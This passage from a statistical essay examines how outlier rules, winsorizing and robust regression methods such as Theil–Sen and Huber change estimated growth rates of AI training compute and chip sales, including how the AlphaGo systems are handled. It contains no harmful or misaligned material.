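Here θ is the share of the outcome's variance left after trimming, and R² is the share the trend explained before trimming. The formula assumes that dates and logged values are jointly normal, so it is only a rough guide for data spread evenly over time. If compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or about 5×, and the date explains 70% of the variance in logged compute, dropping 5% of the pooled values at each end leaves 62.3% of that variance. The slope shrinks to 0.623 ÷ (1 − 0.377 × 0.7) = 0.85 of its true size, which lowers estimated growth to 3.9× a year. If the date explains only 30% of the variance, the estimate falls to 3.1×.

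Winsorizing two years of data together also understates the growth between them. *Winsorizing and trimming in RCTs* (Wicker, 2026) proves that if the treatment in a randomized controlled trial moves every value by the same amount, winsorizing the treated and untreated groups together shrinks the estimated shift towards zero, while winsorizing each group separately preserves it exactly. Growth between two years is a shift of this kind on a log scale. With σ = 1 in both years and true growth of 5×, winsorizing a tenth of the pooled logs at each end gives an estimate of 4.1×, while winsorizing each year separately gives 5×.

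In one trial of a programme for women in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the pooled cut altered 5.8% of the treated women's monthly earnings in the first survey after the programme, but only 3.7% of the other women's. When Wicker cut each group and survey round separately, the estimated effect on earnings rose from 0.20 to 0.31. Wicker recommends always treating time periods separately.

Setting cutoffs separately for each group can raise the false-alarm rate, because each group's cutoffs contain their own random error. In Wicker's simulations with 500 participants and no true effect, a test designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate had a rate of 7.5% on normal data and 10.8% on log-normal data. A forecaster with only 20 or 30 models a year can expect noisy yearly cutoffs too. For trends, applying the cutoff to residuals avoids most of this trade-off, because a single cutoff can cover all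 years without excluding too many models from the early or late ones.

### Symmetric cuts on logarithms

Taking logarithms first solves much of the problem. Iglewicz and Hoaglin show this with the blood-lead levels of 33 children whose fathers worked at a battery plant. On the raw scale, the upper fence was 66 micrograms per decilitre, so the highest reading, 73, counted as an outlier. On a log scale, the fence corresponded to about 98, and no reading was outside it. They caution that an artfully chosen transformation can also hide real outliers.

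A symmetric cut on logs is sound if the logs are symmetric and the target is the median. The errors on the two sides then balance, so the average of the remaining logs still estimates their centre. Trimming an equal share from each end removes the same observations on either scale, so only the averaging differs. At σ = 1, averaging the middle 80% in raw units gives 1.24, while averaging their logs and taking the exponential gives the median, 1.00.

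If the goal is to estimate the total, removing even a few observations can cause a large error. Tukey's fences, applied to the logs of log-normal data, remove only about one observation in 290 from the top. At σ = 1 those observations make up 4.5% of the total, a loss many analysts would accept, but at σ = 2 they make up 24%.

The logs may not be symmetric either. The logarithm of a Pareto-distributed quantity has a long right tail, and Tukey's rule on the logs drops 4.8% of the observations, all of them high, whatever the tail index. The dropped observations account for 36% of the total at an index of 1.5 and 76% at 1.1. Small samples rarely distinguish a Pareto tail from a log-normal one, so an analyst often can't tell whether these figures apply.

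Outlier rules fail in a different way when the data mix different populations. Suppose a database contains small models centred on 10^21 FLOP and large ones centred on 10^25, each group with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. If a fifth of the models are large, both quartiles fall among the small ones, the upper fence is at about 10^23.3, and the rule deletes almost every large model. If the share of large models rises to 30%, the upper quartile falls among them, the fence rises to about 10^30, and the rule deletes none. The average log of compute rises from 21.8 to 22.2 in the full data, which is growth of 2.5×, but from 21.0 to 22.2 after the deletions, which is growth of 16×.

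No threshold fixes this, because the large models are a second group, not errors in the first. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues fitted a separate trend to large-scale models in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), but they chose those models by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a z-score threshold.

### Fences that allow for skewness

Another option is to keep the raw scale and move the fences. Hubert and Vandervieren (2008), in *An adjusted boxplot for skewed distributions*, start from the observation that many ordinary points in skewed data fall outside Tukey's fences, and analysts then wrongly declare them outliers. Their version adjusts each fence using the medcouple, a measure of skewness that a few extreme values can't control. To calculate it, pair every observation above the median with every one below, and for each pair work out:

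((high − median) − (median − low)) ÷ (high − low)

The medcouple (MC) is the median of these ratios. It is 0 for symmetric data and approaches 1 as the right tail lengthens. For right-skewed data the fences are:

lower fence = Q1 − 1.5 × e^(−4 × MC) × IQR

upper fence = Q3 + 1.5 × e^(3 × MC) × IQR

*Statistics for Skewness-adjusted Boxplots* (Verbeke and Maechler) documents these fences for R, and *RobPy* (2024) describes the same ones for Python. Other software can differ. *ggskewboxplots* (Cavus, 2025) gives a simplified medcouple formula that divides the distance between the medians of the upper and lower halves by the IQR. Those two medians are the quartiles, so the ratio is about 1 for any data set, skewed or not.

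The adjustment helps, but it can still remove much of the total from data as skewed as AI spending. By numerical calculation, a log-normal has a medcouple of about 0.40 at σ = 1 and 0.66 at σ = 2. At σ = 1, the adjustment raises the upper fence from 4.1 to about 9.2 times the median and reduces the share of observations above it from 7.8% to 1.3%, which hold 11% of the total. At σ = 2, the adjusted rule still removes 3% of the observations, which hold 55% of the total. If σ rose from 1 to 2, the mean of the remaining observations would grow 2.3×, compared with 4.5× for the mean of all observations.

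A likely reason is how Hubert and Vandervieren chose the exponents. As *Semiparametric regression in Stata* explains, they ran simulations on moderately skewed distributions and looked for a rule that left 0.7% of observations outside the fences. A log-normal with σ = 2 is much more skewed than that. Estimating skewness also makes the method somewhat less robust. Adjusted outlyingness, a related score that uses the same fences, has a breakdown point of 25% according to *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022), about half that of the MAD.

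A simpler adjustment, which Cavus attributes to Kimber, sets the upper fence using only the upper half of the box, at Q3 + 3 × (Q3 − median). It reduces the share of data dropped only from 7.8% to 5.7% at σ = 1, and from 13% to 10% at σ = 2.

### One-sided and unequal cuts

National statistical offices have long handled firm-level data that resemble AI revenue. Winsorizing is a common treatment for highly skewed variables in business surveys (Deroyon and Favre-Martinoz, 2018, *Comparison of the conditional bias and Kokic and Bell methods*). Many offices use a one-sided form, which lowers very large values and leaves small ones unchanged (Clark, Kokic and Smith, 2017, *A comparison of two robust estimation methods for business surveys*).

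This at least makes the direction of the bias explicit. The estimate will be too low, but it will vary less from sample to sample. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on σ. Winsorizing only the top 1% of a log-normal lowers its mean by 3% at σ = 1 but by 23% at σ = 2. Trends add a further difficulty, because totals in a fast-growing industry vary greatly between periods. *A cautionary note on Clark Winsorization* warns that, especially under such variation, the range of values a common one-sided method alters depends heavily on how many influential values the sample contains.

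Trimming more from one tail than from the other can remove a known bias, as long as the skewness used to calibrate the trims persists. The Dallas Fed chose its trims to track inflation from 1977 to 2009, when extreme price falls were generally larger than extreme rises, so it removes more from the upper tail than from the lower. In August 2026 its economists reported that performance was sensitive to the calibration period, and that a version calibrated on a larger sample gave a higher current reading. The original trims may also be slow to register a surge in inflation. For AI series, a forecaster has only a few years of data for such a calibration, and the spread of the data has been changing over those years.

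### Deleting errors and defending the trimmed mean

The most conservative policy is to delete only proven errors. Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend correcting or excluding clearly identified mistakes and keeping outliers whose cause is unknown, even when they look wrong. They advise recording every outlier and running the analysis with and without the doubtful ones. Under this policy, an analyst would correct or remove a compute estimate entered in the wrong unit but keep GPT-3, because its unusually large share of the compute in 2020 was real.

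The policy takes work, and it misses errors that look ordinary. In another of Iglewicz and Hoaglin's examples, an incorrectly set instrument produced four bad readings out of 20, but only one, 17.64 among values near 7.5, stood out. Checking only suspicious values can also introduce bias. If analysts check surprisingly large training runs but accept surprisingly small ones, they will correct the errors that raise the trend and leave those that lower it.

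Trimming is easier to justify when errors are common and nobody can trace them. Bollinger and Chandra cite the historian of statistics Stephen Stigler, who compared estimators on old laboratory measurements of physical constants such as the speed of light and found the 10% trimmed mean the most reliable. Iglewicz and Hoaglin compare trimming's small loss of precision in clean data to an insurance premium. However, all the spread in measurements of the speed of light is error, because it has one true value, while most of the spread in AI spending is real.

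Trimming can still be worthwhile when the data may contain recording errors. Take 100 monthly bills from a log-normal with a median of $1,000 and σ = 1, whose expected mean is $1,649. If someone records a single $1,000 bill in cents, as 100,000, the mean rises to about $2,640, which is 60% too high. The 10% trimmed mean rises only from about $1,240 to $1,270. That is still 23% below the true mean, but nearly all of the shortfall cancels in year-over-year comparisons if σ is stable. Without trimming, a recording error like this in the later year would make flat spending look like growth of 1.6×.

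This defence does not apply to slopes fitted to pooled data. Bollinger and Chandra show that if a fraction of the entries are noise unrelated to the date, the fitted slope shrinks by that fraction. With 5% noise, a slope of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year becomes 0.665, and growth of 5× becomes 4.6×. In the earlier example, dropping 5% of the pooled values from each end reduced growth from 5× to 3.9×, even though the data contained no errors. An analyst who knows that 5% of the entries are noise can instead correct the slope by dividing it by 0.95.

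## Fitting a growth rate that a few points cannot decide

An analyst can limit the influence of extreme values without deleting or capping them by fitting the trend line with a method that no single observation can move far. With ordinary least squares, the usual method, a single extreme observation can move the line far even when the data are logged.

### What least squares on logarithms estimates

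Least squares takes the dates t and the logged values y and chooses the intercept a and slope b that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (y_i − a − b × t_i)²

The resulting line follows the average of the logs. Converted back to raw units, that average is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n values. Bills of $10, $100 and $10,000 have a geometric mean of $215, a median of $100 and an ordinary mean of $3,370. The slope b is therefore the growth rate of the geometric mean. It is also the growth rate of the median if the gap between the mean and median of the logs stays the same from year to year.

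Taking logs reduces the influence of huge values but increases the influence of tiny ones. A bill that falls from $10 to 10 cents moves the average log as far as one that rises from $10,000 to $1 million. A nearly dormant account can therefore distort a log-scale fit, and a bill of zero has no logarithm at all. Some analysts add a small constant to every bill to keep the zeros in the fit, but the constant then determines how far below the line those points lie and how much they affect it.

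### Why the first and last points matter most

The least-squares slope has a simple formula, in which t̄ is the average date:

b = Σ (t_i − t̄) × y_i ÷ Σ (t_i − t̄)²

Each value affects the slope in proportion to its distance in time from the average date, so the earliest and latest values can dominate it. A point's capacity to pull the line towards itself is called its leverage, which equals 1/n + (t_i − t̄)² ÷ Σ (t_j − t̄)².

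Suppose the base-ten logs of training compute are 23, 23.7, 24.4, 25.1 and 25.8 in years 0 to 4. The slope is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or 5× a year, which matches the trend Epoch AI reports for frontier language models. The years differ from their average by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the squares of these differences add up to 10.

Raising the first value by 2, a hundredfold error, changes the slope by −2 × 2 ÷ 10 = −0.4, from 0.7 to 0.3, and estimated growth drops from 5× to 2× a year. Raising the last value by 2 instead gives a slope of 1.1, or 12.6× a year. Raising the middle value leaves the slope at 0.7 but lifts the whole line by 0.4, so every forecast is 2.5 times too high.

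Such errors have less effect when there are more data points. With 60 models spread evenly over the same four years, a hundredfold error in the last one raises estimated growth only from 5× to 5.6×.

The end points of real series are often the least reliable. Epoch AI's January 2026 table of AI chip sales marks Nvidia's first and last quarters as incomplete. The last includes sales only up to 26 October 2025, the first 26 of the quarter's 92 days. If sales were steady through the quarter, leaving that entry in a 16-quarter fit would cut Nvidia's estimated annual growth factor by about a tenth.

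### Fits that limit a point's pull

Least squares is so sensitive because it squares the residuals. Doubling a point's distance from the line quadruples its contribution to the sum being minimized, so one distant point can move the line a long way. Least absolute deviations minimizes the sum of the distances instead. In the five-point example, its slope stays at 0.7 no matter which single value rises by 2. Its breakdown point is still zero, because one model with a badly wrong date could tilt the line. But if the dates are right and evenly spaced, the method can withstand arbitrary errors in up to about a quarter of the values.

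Peter Huber's estimator is a compromise. For a residual r and a threshold k, the cost is:

r² ÷ 2 if |r| is at most k

k × |r| − k² ÷ 2 if |r| is larger

Software usually fits it by repeated least squares, giving each point beyond the threshold a weight of k ÷ |r| and updating the weights until the line stops changing. A common choice for k is 1.345 times a robust estimate of the residuals' standard deviation. In the example, with k set at 0.1 and the first value raised by 2, the slope is 0.65, or 4.5× a year. Raising that value by 20 would also give 0.65, because the point's influence on the fit is capped.

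The Theil–Sen estimator takes the median of the slopes between all pairs of points with different dates. Five points make ten pairs. With the first value raised by 2, the four pairs that include it have slopes of −1.3, −0.3, 0.03 and 0.2, and the other six all have a slope of 0.7, so the median is 0.7. The median is also 0.7 if the middle or last value is raised instead. The intercept is the median of y − b × t, where b is the median slope, so raising the middle value lifts the least-squares line but not this one.

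A pair of points gives a sound slope only if both points are sound. If a share ε of the points is corrupt, about (1 − ε)² of the pairs are sound. This proportion of sound pairs falls to one half when ε is 29.3%, which is the breakdown point of Theil–Sen.

Least trimmed squares can tolerate more outliers. The analyst chooses a number h, often just over half of the observations, and the method finds the line that minimizes the sum of the h smallest squared residuals. The usual algorithm fits lines to many small random subsets. For each line, it keeps the h nearest points, refits, and repeats until the set of points stops changing. This method drops points that are far from the line, whereas trimming pooled values drops extreme values and so flattens a growing trend.

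Robust estimators are less precise than least squares when the data contain no errors. Statisticians measure this loss by efficiency. An estimator with 50% efficiency needs twice as many observations as least squares for the same precision. The table gives efficiencies for large samples with normal residuals and evenly spaced dates.

| Method | What it minimizes or calculates | Breakdown point | Efficiency | Main weakness |
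|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Sum of squared residuals | 0% | 100% | One early or late point can set the slope |
| Least absolute deviations | Sum of absolute residuals | 0%, or about 25% if dates are correct and evenly spaced | 64% | Imprecise on clean data |
| Huber | Squares up to k, then distances | Same as least absolute deviations | 95% | Outliers still pull a little, and k needs a scale estimate |
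| Theil–Sen | Median slope over all pairs | 29% | 95% | A lasting jump near the end can distort it |
| Least trimmed squares | Sum of the h smallest squared residuals | Up to 50% | 7% at h near half | Can discard a whole new trend |

For a short series of AI models or quarters, Theil–Sen is a sensible default because it needs no tuning and loses little precision. Least trimmed squares is more useful for finding suspicious points than for estimating the final slope, since at maximum protection it needs about 14 times as much data as least squares to be equally precise.

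### Outlier or new trend

All of these methods treat a distant point as less informative than the rest, which is a mistake if the point reflects a real change in the trend. In the example with the last value raised by 2, to 27.8, Theil–Sen forecasts 26.5 for year 5 and least squares forecasts 28.1. If the raised value was a recording error, compute in year 5 should be near 26.5, and the least-squares forecast is 40 times too high. If compute made a permanent hundredfold jump and then resumed its old growth, it will be 28.5, and the Theil–Sen forecast is 100 times too low. If growth itself has sped up to the 2.7 orders of magnitude seen in the last year, compute will be 30.5, and both forecasts are far too low.

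The five values are the same in all three cases, so we can't calculate which case is right from them alone. Another year of data would help us decide, and knowing how the last value arose might too.

A robust slope does not adjust well when that year's value arrives. Suppose the year-5 value is 28.5, which puts two of the six points on the new level. That is 33% of the data, above Theil–Sen's breakdown point, and the Theil–Sen slope rises from 0.7 to 1.1, while least squares gives 1.16. Growth was 0.7 throughout apart from the jump, so the right model is a line with a step.

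Break tests formalize this comparison. They fit a single line, then a line whose slope changes at some date (a kink), and often a version that also jumps. The more flexible line always fits at least as well, so analysts penalize the extra parameters. One common score is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, where lower is better:

BIC = n × ln(mean squared residual) + number of parameters × ln n

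In an analysis of training compute up to May 2024, Epoch AI chose the break date with the lowest BIC among those that left at least ten models on each side. For language models that were among the ten largest at release, a single line from June 2017 gave growth of 10× a year. Adding a kink in June 2020 lowered the BIC by 15 and gave growth of 5.0× a year after that date. Epoch AI attributes the slowdown to language models starting small and growing fast until they caught up with the largest models in the rest of AI.

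The test distinguished much less clearly between kinds of break. Allowing a jump as well as a kink produced almost the same BIC but put recent growth at 6.7× a year. Over three years, that is 2.3 times as much growth as 5.0× a year would produce. For notable models of all types, adding a kink made the BIC worse, and the 90% interval for recent growth ran from 3.9× to more than 100,000× a year, presumably because some fits put the break so late that only a few months of data followed it.

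A few outliers can also look like a break in the trend or shift its date, as two AlphaGo game-playing systems did in the wider data on frontier models. Refitting with some observations left out is one way to check for this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures of AI capability. It also fitted each candidate curve to early data, scored its predictions of later points up to six months ahead, and repeated the process with more of the early data included each time. It kept a curve in contention if dropping a single observation or a block of 10% of the data would put that curve ahead of the overall winner at least 5% of the time.

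Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate lines fit best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. This split is stronger evidence of a break than a date found by searching, because it matches a known change in how developers build models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test was unlikely to detect one.

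### The slowdown in chip sales

For AI chip sales, treating a break in the trend as noise gives a bad forecast. Juniewicz and You (2026) found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. In 2023 the rate was roughly 6×, which Epoch AI links to the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to Nvidia's new H100 chip.

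Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from January 2026, fitted one log-linear trend to all the quarters since 2022 and found growth of 3.3× a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. That interval excludes both 2.5× and 6×. It measures uncertainty in the slope if a single line is the right model, but doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong. Over three years, quarterly sales would grow 36-fold at 3.3× a year and 16-fold at 2.5×.

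Nvidia's figures in the same table suggest that a robust method would have done no better, or only slightly better. Measured in H100-equivalents (computing power divided by that of one H100), Nvidia's sales rose from 71,000 in the second quarter of 2022 to 77,000 in the fourth, then to 450,000 in the fourth quarter of 2023 and 832,000 in the third quarter of 2024. Fitted to all ten quarters in that period, least squares gives growth of 3.6× a year and Theil–Sen gives 3.4×, but sales in the final quarter were only 2.4 times those of a year earlier. Theil–Sen can't discard the surge as an outlier, because too many of the pairs of quarters it compares include the surge.

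A change in coverage could also produce a false break, but it can't explain the slowdown in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The data cover Nvidia from 2022 and Google from 2023, but include the other companies only from 2024, just when growth slowed. In the January table, those companies account for about 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024. Adding them would make the total jump upwards, and Nvidia's own sales slowed too.

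It is unclear whether growth has slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI found some sign of it, but the change was not statistically significant and may be a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the chips it makes with Google, then doubled between the second and third quarters, a rate of 16× a year if sustained. But this is one supplier's latest quarter, and a forecaster should wait for more data before changing the slope for the whole market.

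### Quantile lines for different targets

Least absolute deviations fits a line through the median of the data. Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett generalized it in 1978 to any quantile τ. Their method, quantile regression, minimizes a total to which each point above the line adds τ times its distance from the line and each point below adds (1 − τ) times its distance. At τ = 0.5, points on both sides count equally. At τ = 0.9, a point above the line counts nine times as much as one equally far below, so about a tenth of the points end up above the line.

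Quantile regression lets a forecaster fit the target directly, using the median line for the typical user or model and the 0.9 line for heavy users or large models. Quantiles, unlike means, can also be converted directly from logs to raw units. For example, the 0.9 quantile of compute is 10 to the power of the 0.9 quantile of its base-ten log.

For large models, a 0.9 quantile line has an advantage over a trend fitted to the ten largest, since the 0.9 quantile does not rise merely because developers release more models. But it does depend on which models the database includes. If a database leaves out the smaller half of all models, its 0.8 quantile is the 0.9 quantile of the full population. Upper quantiles are also less robust than the median. Among 30 models, only about three lie above the 0.9 line, so a few errors among the largest can move it.

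When the log spread is constant, all quantile lines have the same slope. Diverging slopes mean that the spread is growing. On natural logs, the 0.9 line of a log-normal quantity is 1.2816 × σ above the median line, so:

yearly change in σ = (slope of the 0.9 line − slope of the median line) ÷ 1.2816

Suppose the median grows 5× a year and the 0.9 quantile 6×. The natural-log slopes are 1.61 and 1.79, so σ rises by 0.14 a year. If σ starts at 1.5, it reaches 1.93 after three years, and the ratio of mean to median more than doubles. Over those three years, the mean grows about 6.4× a year, faster than either quantile.

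If a median grows faster than a 90th percentile, extending both growth rates eventually puts the median above the 90th percentile, which is impossible. Between August and September 2026, the median of OpenAI researchers' agent use grew 2.5× and the 90th percentile grew 1.6×. Extending both rates from September would have made the lines cross within five months, but the gap widened again in October. Two dates are too few to establish a trend in the spread, and even a well-measured narrowing eventually has to stop.

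### How uncertain the slope is

The formula for the standard error of a least-squares slope assumes independent residuals with equal variance. The bootstrap does not assume equal variance, and it also works for robust slopes. From a data set of n models, the analyst draws n at random with replacement, so some repeat and others are left out. The analyst then refits the line to this sample. After about 1,000 repetitions, the middle 90% of the slopes form a 90% interval.

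Epoch AI estimated that training compute for notable models grew 4.1× a year from 2010 to May 2024, with an interval of 3.7× to 4.6×. For those released after February 2022, the estimate was 4.4×, but the interval was 1.5× to 11.8×. Over three years, that range compounds to between threefold and 1,600-fold growth. The interval is wider for the later period because it includes fewer models and covers a shorter span, so an error in any one model's compute changes the slope more.

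The bootstrap becomes unreliable on very small samples. For OpenAI's five flagship GPT models, estimated growth was 10.9× a year, with an interval of 4.0× to 62.6×. Five models allow only 126 different resamples, and each model is missing from about a third of draws, so one unusual model can split the growth estimates into two clusters. Epoch AI preferred the trend across all of OpenAI's top models, which was 5.3× a year.

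Ordinary resampling still assumes the observations are independent, but related models are not. Models from one laboratory share its budget, chips and training methods, and several compute estimates are sometimes based on one disclosure. Suppose 30 models consist of ten families of three, each family is released together, and residuals within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the slope is then 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 2 times what the usual formula gives, so the 30 models estimate the slope only as precisely as 15 independent ones would. Theil–Sen does not solve this problem, because its 29% breakdown point is a share of individual models, not of laboratories. If one laboratory supplies a third of the models and all its estimates contain the same error, the slope can be badly wrong.

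Similar growth at several laboratories is also weaker confirmation than it looks. Epoch AI found growth of 5.3× a year at OpenAI, 4.9× at Google DeepMind and 7.1× at Meta. These companies compete and respond to the same advances in chips, so a shock that slowed one would probably slow the others.

Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI spreads each fiscal quarter's sales evenly over the calendar quarters it overlaps. Neighbouring points in the series therefore share some data, and an interval that treats them as independent is probably too narrow. Resampling runs of consecutive quarters instead of single quarters preserves this dependence.

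For models, the equivalent is to resample whole families or laboratories. With only four or five leading laboratories, the resulting interval is rough. It also helps to refit the trend with each laboratory left out in turn, which shows whether one company's training runs determine the slope.

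## How outlier choices changed the training compute trend

Much of the disagreement over how fast training compute has grown comes from two DeepMind training runs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Both 2017 models learned largely from simulated games of Go and used far more compute than most models of their time. Analysts have estimated growth at anywhere from under 1.5× to more than 11× a year, depending on how they treated such runs.

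### Three early estimates

*AI and Compute* (2018), an OpenAI blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated from 15 systems between 2012 and 2018 that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5× a year. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov added seven later models and argued that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years, or at most 1.4× a year. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to 98 models released since 2010 and found a doubling time of 5.6 months, or 4.4× a year.

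These estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. Lyzhov's main evidence was that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. Amodei and Hernandez's series ended with the steep climb to AlphaGo Zero, which raised their estimate of the slope. Lyzhov's estimate was lower because that series began with the lull that followed.

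Sevilla and colleagues checked this by splitting their own data at AlphaZero, a DeepMind game-playing system from December 2017:

| Period | Models | Doubling time | Fitted line, start to end (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 10^16 to 10^21 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 5 × 10^19 to 10^23 |
| Whole period | 93 | 5.7 months | 8 × 10^16 to 7 × 10^22 |

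Compute appears to grow faster both before and after the split than over the whole period, which is possible because the later trend line starts 20 times lower than the earlier one ends. Seven of the 31 early models were exceptionally large, and all seven came from the last 27 months before the split, where points have the most leverage, so they made the earlier line steeper. A sample of 15 systems chosen because they were famous for their size is even more vulnerable to this distortion.

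### The 2022 outlier rules

Sevilla and colleagues resolved the conflict by separating the models into two trends. They calculated a z-score for the log of each model's training compute, relative to models with nearby publication dates, so that growth alone would not make a model look extreme. They dropped models with a z-score below −2. From 2016 on, they labelled models with a z-score at or above 0.76 "large-scale" and the others "regular-scale".

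"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" kept high outliers in order to study the models that were pushing the boundaries of machine learning. The low outliers often came from new areas of research, such as poker, the card game Hanabi and hide-and-seek. The Hanabi and hide-and-seek papers date from 2019, so dropping them raises the recent end of the trend, but only slightly, because they are a handful of models out of 123.

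The authors chose both thresholds to pick out models they had already judged by eye to be outliers. The thresholds make the selection repeatable, but they don't show that large-scale models are a separate population. Of the 79 models since 2016, 19 (24%) were labelled large-scale, which is close to the 22% of values that have a z-score above 0.76 in a single normal distribution.

Anyone trying to reproduce the rule would also have to guess at some details. According to the text, each model is compared with others within 1.5 years, but the table of definitions gives two years. The text lists five low outliers, while a figure caption lists seven. The number of large-scale models is 16, 19 or 20, depending on the table.

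The window also skews the comparison for the newest models, which have only older neighbours. If compute grows by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year and models are evenly spread over time, the average of a backward-looking 1.5-year window is about half an order of magnitude lower than that of a centred one. Fairly ordinary models can therefore be classified as large-scale if they are recent enough, which lowers the end of the large-scale trend.

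The paper's main estimate was that training compute for large-scale models doubled every 9.9 months, or grew 2.3× a year, while compute for regular-scale models doubled about every six months. The authors suggested several explanations for the slower growth, including a chip shortage, limited budgets and large models that companies had not disclosed, but said it might also be noise. Lowering the cutoff for large-scale models from 0.76 to 0.54 raised their number from 20 to 32 and changed their doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. But this check only varies where the line between the groups falls, and it assumes that there are two groups.

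The two trends made a poor basis for a forecast. In one of the paper's fits, the large-scale line ended 30 times higher than the regular-scale line but was rising about half as fast on a log scale. If both lines were extended, they would cross around 2027, after which "large-scale" models would be the smaller ones. The large-scale line also reaches only about 2 × 10^24 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which used roughly ten times as much. A leading model should be somewhat above a line through the average large-scale model, but a tenfold gap after 13 months suggests that the slope was too low.

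### From a z-score to the top ten

In 2024, Epoch AI revisited the trend with 333 compute estimates and redefined a frontier model as one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Between 2010 and May 2024, the training compute of frontier models grew 5.3× a year, with a 90% interval of 4.9× to 5.7×. The old z-score definition, applied to the same data, gave 3.7× (3.4× to 4.0×). Training compute for all notable models grew 4.1× a year.

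The frontier intervals do not overlap, although both describe "the frontier" over the same years. Each interval measures how much the slope would vary with a different sample of models, but not the uncertainty about which models to count. Over five years, growth of 3.7× a year compounds to 690-fold, and growth of 5.3× a year to 4,200-fold.

Epoch AI preferred the top-ten rule because it is less sensitive to outliers and to models with little compute, and because it better matched the researchers' idea of a frontier model. But the rule has its own bias, because it selects a smaller share of models as the database grows. The 2022 data set had 20 models from 2010 to 2016 and 79 from 2016 to 2022, so a top-ten rule includes fairly typical models in the early years and only the largest ones later.

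A selection rule that became stricter over time could account for the whole gap between 4.1× and 5.3× growth a year. Suppose that training compute among models of the same date has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and that the rule gradually shifts from including every model in 2010 to including only the top tenth in 2024. The average of the top tenth of a normal distribution is 1.75 standard deviations above the centre. Spread over 14.4 years, this adds 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, enough to turn growth of 4.1× into 5.4×. The frontier may really have grown faster than the typical model, but the two growth rates alone aren't enough to establish that.

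Epoch AI tested whether the choice of ten mattered and found slopes between 5.15× and 5.44× for every rule from the top five to the top 20. The slope therefore depends little on the number chosen, but all of these rules share the bias that comes from selecting a fixed count from a growing database. A quantile line would largely avoid this bias.

### AlphaGo in or out

A single trend line fitted to data from 2010 onward hides a slowdown in the growth of frontier training compute, which Epoch AI dates to around 2018. One possible explanation is that early experiments were small relative to the hardware available, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation. The two AlphaGo systems strongly affect how sharp the slowdown looks.

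| Fit to the top ten | Recent growth with AlphaGo | Over five years | Recent growth without AlphaGo | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line from 2010 | 5.3× (4.9–5.7) | 4,200-fold | 5.3× (4.9–5.7) | 4,200-fold |
| Slope changes at a break | 3.3× (2.8–4.1) | 390-fold | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) | 1,300-fold |
| Slope and level change at a break | 4.4× (3.7–5.3) | 1,600-fold | 4.8× (3.8–6.0) | 2,500-fold |

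Removing the two systems barely changes the single line, because they fall near the middle of the period and have little leverage. Removing them has a much larger effect when the slope can change in 2018 and the line must stay connected. High points just before the break lift the joint, which steepens the line before it and flattens the line after it. The difference between 3.3× and 4.2× is 0.1 orders of magnitude a year. We would expect this difference if the two systems had raised the joint about fourfold and left the end of the line, 6.3 years later in May 2024, unchanged.

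Epoch AI left both systems out of its preferred estimate. Most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data, which was unusual among models of the time. Game-playing systems are also a poor basis for estimating a trend. For the 13 in their 2022 data, Sevilla and colleagues found a 95% interval from no growth to about 13× a year.

However, developers did pay to train these systems, and the 2022 paper cites rough outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3. Anyone estimating in 2017 how much compute a determined developer could put into one training run should have included the largest example. The argument from simulated data has also weakened, since developers now use a growing share of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns from its own attempts at a task. Epoch AI was also selective in removing only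 the two systems that changed the trend, since its reason for dropping AlphaGo applies equally to AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which also learned games by large-scale reinforcement learning.

Later data favour the higher growth rates. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP, with an estimate of 4.6 × 10^26. The training compute of the largest known model therefore grew about 4.7× a year. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 3.3× a year gives 8 × 10^25 FLOP for February 2025, less than a fifth of Grok-3's compute. Growth of 4.2× a year gives 2.6 × 10^26, just over half. The fits used data only up to May 2024, so Grok-3 is a fair test of them, though it is only one model and a record-setter.

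A forecaster in June 2020 would have done worse. In the data up to then, training compute grew 6.9× a year for the top ten and 3.2× a year for notable models. Projecting these rates from GPT-3 to December 2023 gives 2.7 × 10^26 and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, respectively. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model then, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The top-ten projection was therefore about five times too high, and the notable-model projection was nearly three times too low.

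Whether to exclude AlphaGo should depend on the target. For a forecast of language models, it is better to drop every game-playing system than only two, because an analyst can state that rule before seeing which points don't fit the trend. For a forecast of the largest run of any kind, AlphaGo belongs in the data, and the fit should allow a jump as well as a change of slope. Excluding AlphaGo changes five-year growth by a factor of about 1.5 when the fit allows a jump, compared with 3.3 when it doesn't.

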